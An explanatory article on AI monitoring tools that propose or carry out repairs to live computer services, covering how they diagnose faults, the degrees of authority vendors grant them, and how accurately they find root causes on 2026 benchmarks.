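# Self-healing recommendations from AI monitoring: how reliable they are and who answers for acting on them

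## What is a self-healing recommendation?

A self-healing recommendation is a repair that an AI monitoring tool proposes for a fault in a live computer system. The repair might be restarting a server, undoing a software release or raising a traffic limit. The tool uses data from the system to work out what has probably gone wrong and identify a change that should restore service. The owners decide whether a person must approve the change first or the tool makes it immediately.

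Commerce, communication, finance and public services all run on such systems, and companies keep engineers on duty day and night to repair them. The discipline of keeping them working is called site reliability engineering (SRE). Google created it more than two decades ago, according to *AI in SRE*, a paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on the company's own tools. An "AI SRE" is software that does part of this work.

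### How engineers watch and repair a live service

A running service constantly produces data about itself, called telemetry. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 183 papers on language models in IT operations, describe three main kinds. Metrics are measurements taken over time, such as processor load or response time. Logs are records of events, such as error messages. A trace records one request's path through the many small programs that make up a modern service.

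Operators also set a standard for the service, such as 99.9% of payments going through within two seconds. When a measurement crosses a limit they have chosen, the monitoring software sends an alert, which may be a false alarm. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI tools for this work, defines an incident as a period in which the service fails to meet its standard or is at credible risk of failing.

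In an example from their survey, a new release of a payment service stores objects in a cache with no size limit. Memory fills up, the program keeps pausing to reclaim it, and payments slow down. When the checkout service gets no answer in time, it resends its requests, and the extra traffic slows everything further until the service misses its standard.

The on-call engineer, who responds to alerts from live systems, deals with this first. The alert probably reports slow checkouts, because that is where the problem is visible. The engineer acknowledges it and begins triage, which means grouping related alerts, judging how serious the incident is and finding the team that owns the failing part. To diagnose the problem, the engineer then compares graphs, logs and recent changes across many screens, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues liken to a scavenger hunt. The goal is to find the root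 cause, the earliest condition in the causal chain that an operator could have acted on. In the payment case, that is the faulty release, even though the flood of repeated requests may look stranger on a graph.

Mitigation is any action that restores service, whether or not it removes the root cause. Restarting the payment program empties the cache, which helps only until the cache fills again. Rolling back to the previous release removes the cause. The engineer chooses one of these actions, carries it out and watches until response times and any backlog of waiting requests return to an acceptable state. Time to mitigate is the time from the start or detection of the incident until service is back, and companies usually report it as an average. In the later follow-up, the engineers write an account of what happened and correct the code. They may also add a monitor or revise the runbook, the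 written procedure for handling a known kind of incident.

### What counts as a recommendation

A self-healing recommendation, also called a remediation recommendation, specifies an operation and the component to apply it to. In the payment case, "checkout is slow" is an alert, "the latest payment release fills up its memory" is a diagnosis, and "roll the payment service back to version 41" is a recommendation. The recommendation becomes a repair only when a person or a program runs it. When Google scores its own tools, it counts a proposed mitigation as correct only if it matches the exact parameters, such as the specific program and version, so a vague suggestion to roll something back is not counted as correct.

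Most of the sample recommendations that AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives for its own agent are mundane, such as rolling back a code change that has overloaded a database or raising a limit that traffic has exceeded. The agent also proposes preventive improvements, such as a more sensitive alarm. Engineers can take their time over those, but proposals that arrive during an incident are harder to weigh.

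A tool can recommend a sensible repair without having found the root cause. In Microsoft's example for its Azure SRE Agent, an alert reports high memory on a production server at 3:47 a.m. The agent finds that memory has climbed for two hours to 94%, sees no recent release that would explain it, and retrieves a record of a similar problem that a restart fixed. It recommends a restart, the engineer presses Approve, memory drops to 42%, and the agent reports the incident resolved. The restart may well be the right response at that hour, but nobody has learned why the memory was filling, and the fault is presumably still there.

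Acting on a recommendation changes the system, so a wrong recommendation can do damage that a wrong alert cannot do directly. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for how much of the system an action can damage if it is wrong. This depends partly on when the action is taken. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that removing one cluster of machines from the pool that receives traffic may carry little risk on an ordinary day but a high risk when the region is at peak load.

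### Where the idea came from

Engineers automated simple repairs long before anyone used AI for them. For example, they wrote supervising programs that restart other programs after a crash. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, controllers similarly keep comparing what is running with what the owner asked for and correct any differences.

IBM called the wider ambition autonomic computing. Its programme, which began in 2001, was modelled on the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and breathing without conscious effort. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), by Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess, set out the programme and listed self-healing among four properties that computer systems should have, alongside self-configuration, self-optimisation and self-protection. In their design, software runs a loop in which it monitors a component,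 analyses what it observes, plans a change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge at every step. Today's tools still follow roughly the same loop, and Zhao and colleagues treat them as an extension of it.

The hard part was analysing and planning for faults that nobody had foreseen. Machine learning helped with the analysis. In 2016 the research firm Gartner introduced the term "AIOps", for artificial intelligence for IT operations. AIOps models learn what normal telemetry looks like and flag departures from it, or rank the components most likely to be at fault. Zhang and colleagues point out that each model did only one task, and that even a minor change to the monitored system could make it inaccurate until somebody retrained it. Most attempts at automatic repair went no further than sorting the incident or suggesting a solution.

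Language models eased some of these limits, because they can read logs, code and runbooks as text and often need no separate training for each task. Research on using them for IT operations grew sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Some of the resulting systems wrote advice based only on the incident description they were given. From 2023 on, researchers also built agents, which are language models that pursue a goal by repeatedly choosing tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. If a service responds slowly, for example, an agent can look up traces, then check a recent release, and call a person if it finds too little evidence to continue.

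Microsoft presents its agent's ability to choose an action to suit the context as the advantage over scripts, which run the same action every time. The same symptom might lead the agent to restart a server in one case and to add capacity in another. This flexibility means that nobody can read an agent beforehand and know what it will do, as an engineer can with a short repair script.

### Four degrees of authority

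How much a tool may do on its own is separate from how well it reasons, so a crude script may be allowed to restart servers unsupervised while a very capable model isn't allowed to change anything. There are four levels of authority, illustrated here with a web server that is running low on memory.

With advice only, the engineer gathers the evidence and the tool comments on it, as when someone pastes an error message into a chatbot and reads that a restart could help. With read-only investigation, the tool collects the evidence itself. It queries the memory graphs and release history, reports a probable cause and may suggest a repair, but it cannot change the server. An engineer who agrees that a restart is needed must do it by hand.

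Under approve-then-act, the tool prepares the restart and carries it out once the engineer approves. Under bounded automatic action, the tool acts without approval in cases that people have defined in advance. For example, it might restart any test server that runs out of memory and report afterwards, while still needing approval to restart servers that customers use.

Published scales number these degrees differently, so "level 3" can mislead when the scale isn't named. Zhao and colleagues put advice only at level 1, read-only investigation at level 2, approve-then-act at level 3, and bounded automatic action at level 4. Google puts both advice only and read-only investigation at level 1, approve-then-act at level 2, and bounded automatic action at level 3. Its level 4 is for a system that manages whole incidents by itself, including unfamiliar ones.

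### What is on sale, and what it may do by default

Most research systems are cautious, and only two of the 22 that Zhao and colleagues audited could make changes. The large cloud providers now offer systems that can do more, though customers usually have to turn this on in the settings.

AWS made its DevOps Agent generally available on 31 March 2026 and has since renamed it AWS Ops Agent (AWS, 2026). At first the agent could investigate and propose changes, but it could not alter a customer's cloud resources until 25 August, when AWS added "directed actions". According to AWS's *What's new* page, read-only actions are on by default, while actions that create or modify resources are off. To enable these, a customer must first register a role that caps what the agent can do in an account, and then switch on agent actions. Even then, a person must approve every change, and the agent does not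 delete resources even with approval.

In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, Takayama (2026) tested the agent's new powers on two demonstration faults. For the first, Takayama deleted a firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent's plan included the operation for adding such a rule, but the agent could not run it because the operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions. A customer can therefore receive a recommendation that the agent cannot carry out, even with approval, and must then make the change by hand. The second fault was in a network route. After Takayama pressed Approve, the agent added the route and the application recovered. AWS's *Document history* shows that by 2 December AWS had documented mitigation plans that run one stage at a time and that an operator can stop or roll back. The agent can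 therefore only investigate with read-only access by default, and at most it can make changes after approval.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, generally available since March 2026, can go further and make changes itself. Microsoft has deployed more than 1,300 of these agents across its own services. Each agent's permissions determine what it can reach, and its run mode determines whether it needs approval before acting. By default, an agent has only read access, and it has no access if the customer assigns it no resources. To change anything, it needs either a role from the customer or temporary access that a user grants at the time.

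The agent's run modes allow more automatic action than they first appear to. Microsoft calls Review the default mode, in which the agent asks before it changes Azure infrastructure, and recommends it for production incidents. But the listed default for an incident response plan, which configures how the agent handles incoming incidents, is Autonomous. A customer who has granted write access and keeps a new plan's default settings would therefore get bounded automatic action, contrary to Microsoft's advice for production. An earlier version of the same documentation listed a safer default for these plans, Review, and treated the agent-wide setting as a limit that no plan could exceed. That setting is now only a fallback. Even in Review mode, the agent can send emails and post messages without showing an approval button.

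At its Ignite 2026 conference, Microsoft also previewed a more restricted agent inside Azure Container Apps, a service for hosting applications. In its *azure sre agent* posts, Microsoft describes this agent as read-only, meaning that it asks before reading anything and only proposes fixes.

Google has built tools for its own engineers that cover most of the four degrees. AI Alert intercepts an alert and gathers facts for about two minutes before a person sees it, but it cannot change anything. AI Operator investigates and then selects a mitigation. It needs a human engineer to accept critical operations but handles minor incidents alone. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, the agent then waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears. If it does not, the agent investigates again and forms a new plan. If it cannot find the cause, it hands the incident to a person with the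 full history of its investigation.

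## How does a monitoring tool arrive at a proposed fix?

Most tools that propose repairs follow a similar sequence. They detect abnormal behaviour, group the alerts it causes, gather evidence, compare possible causes and look up how people handled similar faults. Then they choose a repair and check whether it worked. The payment incident from the previous section, in which a new release stores objects in a cache with no size limit, illustrates each step. Its details and numbers are fictional but realistic.

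A shop's checkout service sends 200 payments a second to a payment service, which runs as ten copies with 4 GB of memory each. At 13:00 engineers replace version 41 with version 42 in the main data centre and leave a smaller, second data centre on version 41. Each copy used to need about 1 GB, but version 42 never deletes anything from its cache, so each copy's memory use grows by 2 GB an hour. At 14:00 each copy reaches 3 GB and pauses so often to reclaim memory that half of all calls take longer than two seconds.

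Checkout times out each call to the payment service after two seconds and makes up to three attempts per payment. If half the calls fail at each attempt, 200 payments a second lead to 200 first attempts, 100 second attempts and 50 third attempts, so the payment service receives 350 calls a second instead of 200. One payment in eight fails all three times, and checkout queues those 25 orders a second to try again later.

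### Noticing the fault

The simplest detector compares a measurement with a fixed limit. An alarm set at 90% of memory would go off at 14:18, eighteen minutes after customers started to wait. With a lower limit, the alarm would go off sooner, but it would also go off for programs that safely use a lot of memory.

Google's cloud customers use the same products so differently that one limit rarely suits them all. Malesevic and Heiser, in the blog post *Where and how Google is deploying agentic AI to improve operations*, therefore describe a second method, in which a model such as Google's TimesFM detects departures from a service's regular behaviour. Such a detector might flag the payment service at 13:15, when each copy uses 1.5 GB of memory instead of the expected 1 GB. But no customer has noticed a problem by then, and a new release may legitimately need more memory. Papapanagiotou and colleagues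 warn that a statistical detector can flag feature launches and ordinary shifts in traffic as failures.

In the example, an alarm on the share of payments that finish within two seconds goes off at 14:03. More alerts follow for slow checkouts, unusually heavy payment traffic and a growing queue of orders. The tool has to recognise that all these alerts belong to one incident. It can use their timing and a map of which services call which. COLA, one of the systems Zhao and colleagues review, groups the clear cases by statistical correlation and passes only the ambiguous pairs to a language model. Grouping mistakes can hide useful evidence. For example, an engineer who received only the traffic alert might attribute it to strong sales and add more servers.

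### Gathering evidence

Google's AI Alert is a documented production example of the next step. When an alert goes off, its agents query monitoring systems, logs, records of production changes and dependency maps in parallel. They look for related anomalies, recent releases or configuration changes, and similar past incidents, and they may suggest possible causes. The investigation is limited to about two minutes because, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, a longer one would delay the repair. AI Alert attaches its findings to the original alert, with links to the source data so the engineer can check them.

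For the payment fault, a tool like this could report by 14:05 that memory has been rising since 13:00, that version 42 went out at 13:00 and that calls are up by 75%. Whether it finds the release depends on how far back it looks. IBM says its Instana tool collects changes from a window around the start of the incident, for example from 60 minutes before to 20 minutes after. If the tool counted from the 14:03 alert, that window would start at 13:03 and miss the release by three minutes. A slow leak causes problems long after the change that introduced it. A longer window would catch the release, but it would also include more unrelated changes.

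Collecting everything can also fail, because a language model can miss the decisive clue among so many logs. Instana therefore gives its model one component at a time, along with the component's near neighbours and the relevant logs, traces and metrics.

### Comparing explanations

Several explanations fit the first facts about the payment incident. Customers might be placing more orders, the payment database might be slow, or version 42 might be faulty. To choose between them, the tool needs observations that would come out differently depending on which is true:

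- The number of distinct orders is still 200 a second, so the extra calls are retries and not new customers.
- The database answers as quickly as it did in the morning.
- Memory is flat in the second data centre, where version 41 is still running.

The comparison between data centres is the strongest evidence that the release caused the problem, because memory use rose only where version 42 was running. Coincidence could explain why it rose after 13:00, but not why it rose only in those data centres.

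The most abnormal component may not be the one at fault. Zhao and colleagues point out that retries and queues can make a service affected by a fault look worse than the service where it started. They recommend that a tool keep several hypotheses open and record the evidence for and against each. Instana does something similar by using a model to classify each component as a root cause, a symptom or inconclusive, and to assess whether the fault is spreading along a particular connection. Checkout would then count as a symptom, and the search would continue in the payment service.

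Language models seem to be weaker at finding the cause of a fault than at reading the evidence. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Anthropic reliability engineer Palcuie (2026) rates them as superhuman at observing logs and traces but says they still struggle to tell causation from correlation. Older methods that trace faults through a dependency graph can help. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) note that these methods need less computing power and are easier to interpret than language models, and argue that language models should complement them.

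### Looking up runbooks and past incidents

The tool also searches for how people handled similar faults. Google's AI Insights system extracts lessons from past incidents and makes them available to its agents. Other Google agents revise runbooks based on how engineers use them during incidents, and can write new ones afterwards.

Written troubleshooting guides seem to speed up mitigation. In *Nissist*, An, Yang and colleagues (2024) analysed about 1,000 high-severity incidents at Microsoft and found that the average time to mitigate was 60% shorter when a guide existed. Some of that difference may arise because familiar faults are more likely to have guides and are probably easier to repair. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) also found faster mitigation with guides, and describes a case where following one immediately revealed that an application's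 secret keys had expired.

For the payment service, the search returns two records with different fixes. The runbook for high memory recommends restarting the copies one at a time, while a report from an earlier incident describes a leak that went away only after a rollback. The tool has to decide which record fits the current problem, and the evidence about version 42 favours the incident report.

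### Choosing the operation and its target

A restart empties the cache and brings each copy back to 1 GB. Payments are fast again within a couple of minutes. But version 42 is still running, so memory keeps growing at 2 GB an hour. An hour later it is back at 3 GB and payments slow down again.

Adding memory can delay a problem without fixing its cause. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026), a field study of the coding agent Claude Code on eight database incidents at a large technology company, describes a program that kept crashing because it loaded a marketing campaign's entire audience into memory at once. The first fix doubled its memory limit from 2 GB to 4 GB. This stopped the crashes, but the program still loaded the whole audience, revealing the next fault, a database lock that timed out.

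Rolling back to version 41 removes the unlimited cache itself, so memory stays near 1 GB. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when dozens of changes go out in quick succession, a rollback can also remove bug fixes and security patches. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) adds that a normally safe rollback may not be safe while the service is receiving a configuration change.

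Restarting can still be the right first step when nobody knows the cause. *Deoxys* (2024), a paper on repairing unhealthy machines in a large cloud, notes that finding a root cause can take hours or days, so operators have to choose between actions such as rebooting and redeploying while knowing little about the failure. In the payment case, an engineer could reasonably restart the service at once and use the hour this gives them to confirm the cause and roll back.

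The tool must also pick the right target. In the example, the customer-facing alert comes from checkout, but restarting checkout would leave the payment service's memory full. Restarting one of the payment service's ten copies would help only a tenth of the service. At 14:12, the tool recommends that the owners roll all ten copies back to version 41. The engineer approves at 14:18, and the rollback finishes at 14:24.

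### Checking the result

A command that finishes without an error shows only that the platform carried it out, so the tool has to check the service again to see whether the fix worked. At 14:24 memory is back to about 1 GB, payments take less than two seconds and the retries have stopped.

The incident isn't over, though. For 24 minutes, 25 orders a second went into the queue, so 36,000 customers are still waiting for their payments to go through. A background program resubmits the payments at 100 a second, which takes six minutes. New payments keep arriving at 200 a second, so the payment service carries 50% more than its normal load until 14:30. If the background program had no speed limit, it could overload the service again. Recovery is complete only when the queue is empty and payments are still fast.

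A restart could pass the same checks, because memory would fall, payments would speed up and the queue would drain. To tell the two repairs apart, the tool would have to check whether memory was rising again, or wait an hour.

The check that Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe for AI Operator has this limit, because the system investigates again only if the alert persists after a set period. If that period is short, an agent relying on this check alone would accept the restart as a fix, and the fault would trigger a new alert an hour later.

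### Four designs

Tools differ mainly in where their proposed repairs come from.

| Design | What it can propose | Likely proposal for the payment fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The action someone wrote down for a symptom | Restart any copy above 90% memory |
| Learned choice, such as Microsoft's Narya | One of a few actions on a physical machine | Nothing, or a move to another machine |
| Retrieval from guides, such as Nissist | Steps from a guide or an earlier incident | A restart, or a rollback if someone recorded one |
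| Tool-using agent | Any repair it can work out from the evidence | A rollback, if it connects the leak to the release |

#### Fixed rules

Rules are fast and predictable, but a rule can work exactly as its author intended and still leave customers with slow payments. With the rule in the table, each payment copy would work well for an hour, run slowly for 18 minutes until it reached 90%, then restart and repeat the cycle.

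Rules also go out of date. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) explains why Microsoft wanted to improve on the 51 rules its engineers maintained for predicting which machines in its Azure cloud would fail. For example, a rule might act on a drop in a processor's speed because the drop can mean the processor is about to fail. If a later update slows processors on purpose to save energy, the rule will disrupt healthy machines. Engineers also tended to change rules after individual customers complained, without testing whether the changes helped customers overall.

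Some rule-based systems allow more than one possible fix. *Enhancing Network Failure Mitigation with Performance-Aware Ranking* (2023) describes network tools in which operators list a few possible repairs for each type of failure and the software ranks them for the incident at hand.

#### A learned choice among a few actions

Narya, the system that Levy and colleagues built, predicts which hosts will fail soon and learns which action works best. Hosts are the physical machines that run customers' virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Narya can stop placing new virtual machines on a suspect host, move the existing ones elsewhere while they run, restart the host's operating system, send the host for repair or do nothing. Engineers define the permitted combinations of these actions in advance, because free experimentation could harm customers.

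Narya learns partly by running A/B tests. It randomly assigns hosts with the same predicted fault to different actions, then counts how often customers' virtual machines are interrupted, including on the hosts that received the moved machines. Once one action is clearly better, Narya uses it everywhere.

During a test, though, many hosts receive the worse action. Narya's alternative is a method called Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with a probability equal to the current estimate that it is the best:

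P(choose action *a*) = P(*a* has the lowest expected cost, given past results)

Narya treats the action that leads to the fewest interruptions as the best. If the results so far give live migration an 80% chance of being best, Narya picks it 80% of the time and tries the other actions the rest of the time. Older results gradually count for less, so the system can adapt when the cloud changes.

Narya learns slowly because it has to monitor a host for 10 to 30 days to see the effect of an action, and it can keep using a wrong estimate in the meantime. A false prediction can also lead it to disturb a healthy host. Even so, Levy and colleagues report fewer interruptions than under the fixed rules.

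The short list of actions makes the results measurable but excludes many repairs. Narya has no suitable action for the payment fault, which lies inside a customer's program. Live migration copies a virtual machine's memory to the new host, so the overfull cache would move too, and Narya's soft restart of the host also preserves that memory. Microsoft kept this narrow approach in a newer system, which became operational in 2024. *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, by Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues, describes a more advanced learning method, but the main actions are still to block new work, migrate existing work and send the machine for repair.

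#### Retrieval from troubleshooting guides

Nissist can propose a much wider range of repairs, but only ones that somebody has written down. It uses a language model to turn Microsoft's troubleshooting guides into small linked entries. Each entry records a purpose, an action and what to do next depending on the result. Nissist fills gaps in the guides with solutions from engineers' discussions of past incidents.

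When an engineer describes a problem, Nissist finds the entries whose purpose matches and fills in details such as the service name. In An and colleagues' example, two services have lost their connection. Nissist queries the network monitor, finds that most readings for the last 30 minutes are zero, and follows the link for that result to an entry for checking whether other clusters of machines have the same problem. The next entry may come from another team's guide, which an engineer might not have thought to open.

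If no entry fits, Nissist tells the engineer that the incident is beyond its scope. If an entry fits but no software can carry out the action, it passes that step to the engineer. An entry that fits the symptom but gives the wrong advice is more dangerous. For example, if the payment team's guide recommends only a restart for high memory, Nissist may well retrieve that advice even when the graphs clearly point to version 42 as the cause.

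#### A tool-using agent

An agent can look for evidence that no guide mentions. *EviRCA* (2026) describes agents that choose which telemetry to inspect and often write the code to analyse it. It contrasts them with systems that read only incident reports and so cannot locate a fault in live telemetry.

Carlesso and Medrano Llamas walk through a simulated outage at Google. The model collects the alert's details, looks for metrics that move together and searches the logs for unusual patterns. It then chooses from a fixed set of standard mitigations, such as redirecting traffic, rolling back, restarting or adding capacity. It proposes a restart, which the engineer approves, but the restart fails. The model finds that the other programs in the same cluster are healthy, which suggests that the fault lies in this program or its configuration. The engineer then points it to the program's source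 code, and in under two minutes it finds an error in a recent configuration change and drafts a correction. The example shows how a model can use a failed repair as evidence for its next attempt, with an engineer telling it where to look, but a simulation on a company blog can't show how often this works.

AI Operator does more of this without direction. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, it runs several investigations in parallel, using examples of how experts investigated similar incidents, and tests its hypotheses before selecting a mitigation. It uses whatever Google's teams can supply of signals from conventional monitoring tools, written instructions for particular mitigations, and sample investigations. It can start further agents to examine one part of the problem in depth. A long investigation can cause the model to lose track or invent facts, so the designers minimize the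 text at each step. Engineers can watch the steps, comment on them and redirect the agent. Separate software checks the selected mitigation before running it.

An agent's freedom also gives it more ways to go wrong. IBM, which sells a more constrained alternative, says agents can query the wrong cluster, use the wrong time period or repeat the same request until the results crowd out useful evidence. An agent can also settle on an early explanation and then look for evidence to support it. In the payment case, it might see the surge in calls and propose more servers without counting the distinct orders.

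### What the tool cannot see

Some wrong proposals come from sound reasoning about incomplete evidence. Pinto's field study gives the most detailed account of this. Five of its eight incidents involved operations that interfered with each other when they ran at the same time. In all five, the agent lacked some access to the live system and began with a wrong explanation that was consistent with the evidence it had.

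In that company the agent could write a database query, but a person had to run it. By the time the result came back, the lock that caused the problem might have gone. In one incident the agent went through six wrong hypotheses before measurements led to the repair, a change to one setting. Better access might not have been enough, since in four of the five cases Pinto also found a reasoning error, such as holding on to an early explanation. The study covers one agent at one company, and Pinto both directed the agent's work and judged it. A less expensive model, DeepSeek, handled about 79% of the model calls, so a stronger model might have made fewer of these errors.

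Telemetry can have gaps even when the tool has full access. Many systems keep only a sample of traces, average their metrics or run on clocks that disagree slightly. If the payment team recorded only the average memory use across both data centres, the tool could not make the comparison that points to version 42. Zhao and colleagues add that a well-monitored component can look more suspicious simply because it produces more evidence. They recommend that a tool mark missing data. When the evidence fits more than one remaining explanation, they recommend that the tool report the uncertainty or request another measurement.

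Runbooks describe the system as it was when someone wrote them. Suppose the payment runbook describes a restart as harmless because the database holds every unfinished payment. If a later release started keeping some of them in memory for speed, a restart would lose those payments. The runbook would still match the symptom, and records of earlier successful restarts would make the advice look safer than it is.

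The map can also miss dependencies, because a map drawn from traces contains only the connections that the traces recorded. It might omit an accounting program that reads the payment database directly once a night. If that program now uses a field that version 42 added, rolling back to version 41 could restore payments by 14:30 but make the accounting program fail at midnight.

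## How often does the tool find the right cause?

In tests published in 2026, the best AI agents correctly diagnosed roughly 70% to 85% of the faults that researchers planted in small demonstration systems. They did much worse when a system was slow but nothing had visibly broken, and many of their correct answers rested on incomplete evidence. The scores depend heavily on which faults the testers choose, what data the agent can see and what counts as correct.

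### How testers score a diagnosis

In the payment incident, the right diagnosis is that version 42 of the payment service fills its memory with a cache that has no size limit. If a tool reports that the service ran out of memory because of heavy traffic, it has the right component but the wrong cause. That answer would pass a test that checks only the component and fail one that also checks the cause.

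The strictest method is exact match, which compares the answer with a fixed label. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts a diagnosis as correct only if it names the right component and the right type of fault. Exact matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it can reject a good answer because of its wording. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents often gave correct diagnoses that failed to match the label. *Cloud-OpsBench* avoids this problem by giving the agent a list of the permitted labels. That makes its test easier than a real incident, where nobody supplies a list of possible causes.

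Top-k scoring counts a tool's ranked list of causes as a success if the right cause is among the first *k* entries. With *k* = 5, if the payment service was the cause and the tool ranked it fifth, the tool would get full credit, although an engineer working down the list would first have to rule out four wrong causes.

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) penalises long lists. An answer that omits any of the true causes scores zero. Otherwise, the score is:

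score = true causes named ÷ all components named

In the payment case, naming only the payment service would score 1, while naming it along with checkout, the database and the order queue would score 0.25. An average of 50% could come from an agent that is exactly right half the time, or from one that always finds the cause but also names one component that isn't a cause. In either case, the agent's list contains all the true causes at least half the time.

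When the diagnosis is a written explanation, researchers often measure how closely its text resembles what the engineers wrote. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) used four such measures in *CloudIR-Bench*. One, BLEU-4, counts matching runs of up to four words, and another, BERTScore, compares words by meaning. GPT-4.1's diagnoses of Google Workspace incidents scored 3 out of 100 on BLEU-4 and 82 on BERTScore. When the researchers read a sample of diagnoses from three models, they judged 26.4% correct, which no one would have predicted from either measure.

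One example shows how a wrong answer can score well. Google's customers could not attach files to support requests because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The model attributed the problem to a fault in the "backend service, API, or database". Its answer still scored highly because it repeated the symptom, failed file uploads, which also appears in the engineers' explanation.

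A fourth method uses another language model as the judge. In Clark and colleagues' version, the judge answers nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the diagnosis identifies the component where the fault began and whether it gives details like the wrong port number. A diagnosis passes if it scores at least 7/9. The main judge agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. Two other models agreed with the expert on 85 and 88, and with each other on 97. Clark and colleagues take this as evidence that the checklist matters more than the choice of judge, though the two models may share some of the same mistakes. Tran and colleagues decided against model judges, partly because models tend to favour their own output. That concern applies here, since the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also powered one of the agents under test.

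All four methods depend on how far back the reference answer traces the fault. In *How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team*, Shan and Ratchford describe an incident at the monitoring company Datadog in which a program kept crashing. An early version of the company's agent reported that the program had run out of memory, an answer they call superficially correct. A newer version found that unusually large messages had filled the memory. Both versions would have passed a test whose reference answer was "out of memory".

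### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The first large study of language models for this task, by Ahmed and colleagues in 2023, drew on more than 40,000 incidents at Microsoft. The researchers trained GPT-3 models further on past incident reports and had them write likely causes and fixes for other incidents. The study scored the results largely by text similarity, so its scores don't measure how often the models were right, although Tran and colleagues summarise it as showing that models can identify causes accurately.

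OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether models can find the causes of failures in recorded telemetry. The best model in the original paper solved 11.34% of the benchmark's 335 failures.

Scores on the 2026 tests are much higher, but they can't be compared directly because the tasks and scoring differ. The latest ITBench-AA figures come from Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* leaderboard as of late November.

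| Source | Incidents | What the AI works from | Best diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis and IBM, May 2026 | 59 | Recorded telemetry | 47% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | Same benchmark | Recorded telemetry | 56.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Clark and colleagues | 90 | A live test system | 72.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | 754 | Saved responses from a test system | 78% on a smaller system (GLM-5.1), 68% on a larger one (GPT-5) |
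| Tran and colleagues | 125, checked by hand | A title and short summary | 27% (GPT-4.1) |

The best score on ITBench-AA rose by nine points in six months. In November, an OpenAI model came first, Step 5 Preview was a close second with 55.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was third with 52.5%. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra was not in the top three, but it took the fewest steps of any model, about 13 per incident.

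Taking more steps does not necessarily help either. In May, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis and IBM explain that models that investigate for too long add symptoms to their list of causes, or add the software that the testers used to create the fault. The second error may have little relevance to real outages, because that software did start the staged incident, and real outages usually involve no such software.

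The low score in the last row reflects how little information the models had. One report in Tran and colleagues' collection summarises an incident as Gmail delivering email late around the world on 27 April 2022. The cause was a configuration change that affected how Gmail managed traffic, which no engineer could work out from that summary, so the test partly measures guessing. The three models in the hand-checked sample were also well behind the best available in 2026.

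The tests by Clark and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues are closer to an agent's real work because the agent chooses what to inspect. Clark and colleagues use a live system, which behaves slightly differently each time. Wang and colleagues plant a fault once, save the responses of 12 diagnostic tools and replay them, so every agent investigates the same incident.

The software around the model also affects accuracy. GLM-5.1 diagnosed 81% of faults on the smaller system when Wang and colleagues ran it in a simple loop limited to 50 tool calls, and 86% when they ran it inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most of the models they tested date from 2025 or early 2026, so newer ones may well do better. But their larger system has only 41 services, and a big company's production system is far more complicated.

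### Which faults agents miss

A model's average score can hide complete failure on one kind of fault. On the larger system in Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-5 diagnosed 88% of the faults they class as easy, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The easy faults often leave an explicit error message. The hard ones on that system were performance problems, such as network delays, in which every program can look healthy while customers wait. Qwen3.5-Plus did best on these hard faults, diagnosing 29% of them.

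Clark and colleagues similarly found that agents handled faults in applications well but did much worse with faults elsewhere, such as in the operating system or hardware. Success at diagnosis and repair combined varied by up to 40% across kinds of failure. When two faults occurred at once, agents tended to explain only part of the problem. Harmless disturbances that the testers added, such as an unrelated program crashing and recovering, sometimes misled the agents.

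One of their scenarios resembles the payment incident. A hotel-booking application times out internal calls after 50 milliseconds and retries them up to 30 times. The testers send it 3,000 requests a second and briefly overload its processors. The calls time out, and the retries keep the system overloaded even after the processors recover. An agent that looks only for something broken at that moment will not find the brief processor overload that started the failure.

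Agents also confuse the component that reports an error with the one that causes it. A database failure, for example, can fill the logs of every service that uses the database. On Wang and colleagues' larger system, Qwen3.5-Plus identified the right type of fault in 79% of cases but the right component in only 67%. On the smaller system, it was more common for agents to find the right component but misidentify the fault. GPT-5 found the right component in 86% of cases but got both right in only 68%.

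Examples from past incidents do not always help. When Wang and colleagues gave three models records of successful investigations with similar symptoms, average accuracy rose from 70% to 79% on the smaller system but fell from 58% to 56% on the larger one. Similar symptoms can have different causes, so a retrieved example may lead the agent to the wrong one.

### Why knowledge tests give much higher scores

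Models do far better at answering questions about reliability engineering. Two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models scored about 95% on *SRE-skills-bench*, a test from Rootly AI Labs, the research arm of a company that sells incident-management software.

Several of the tasks Rootly describes are multiple-choice. Some cover subjects such as storage security and Kubernetes, and others require the model to match a code change to the proposal it came from. Each question includes the relevant information, and the right answer is among the options. During an incident, however, an agent has to decide what to look up, recognise which results matter and judge when it has enough evidence to stop.

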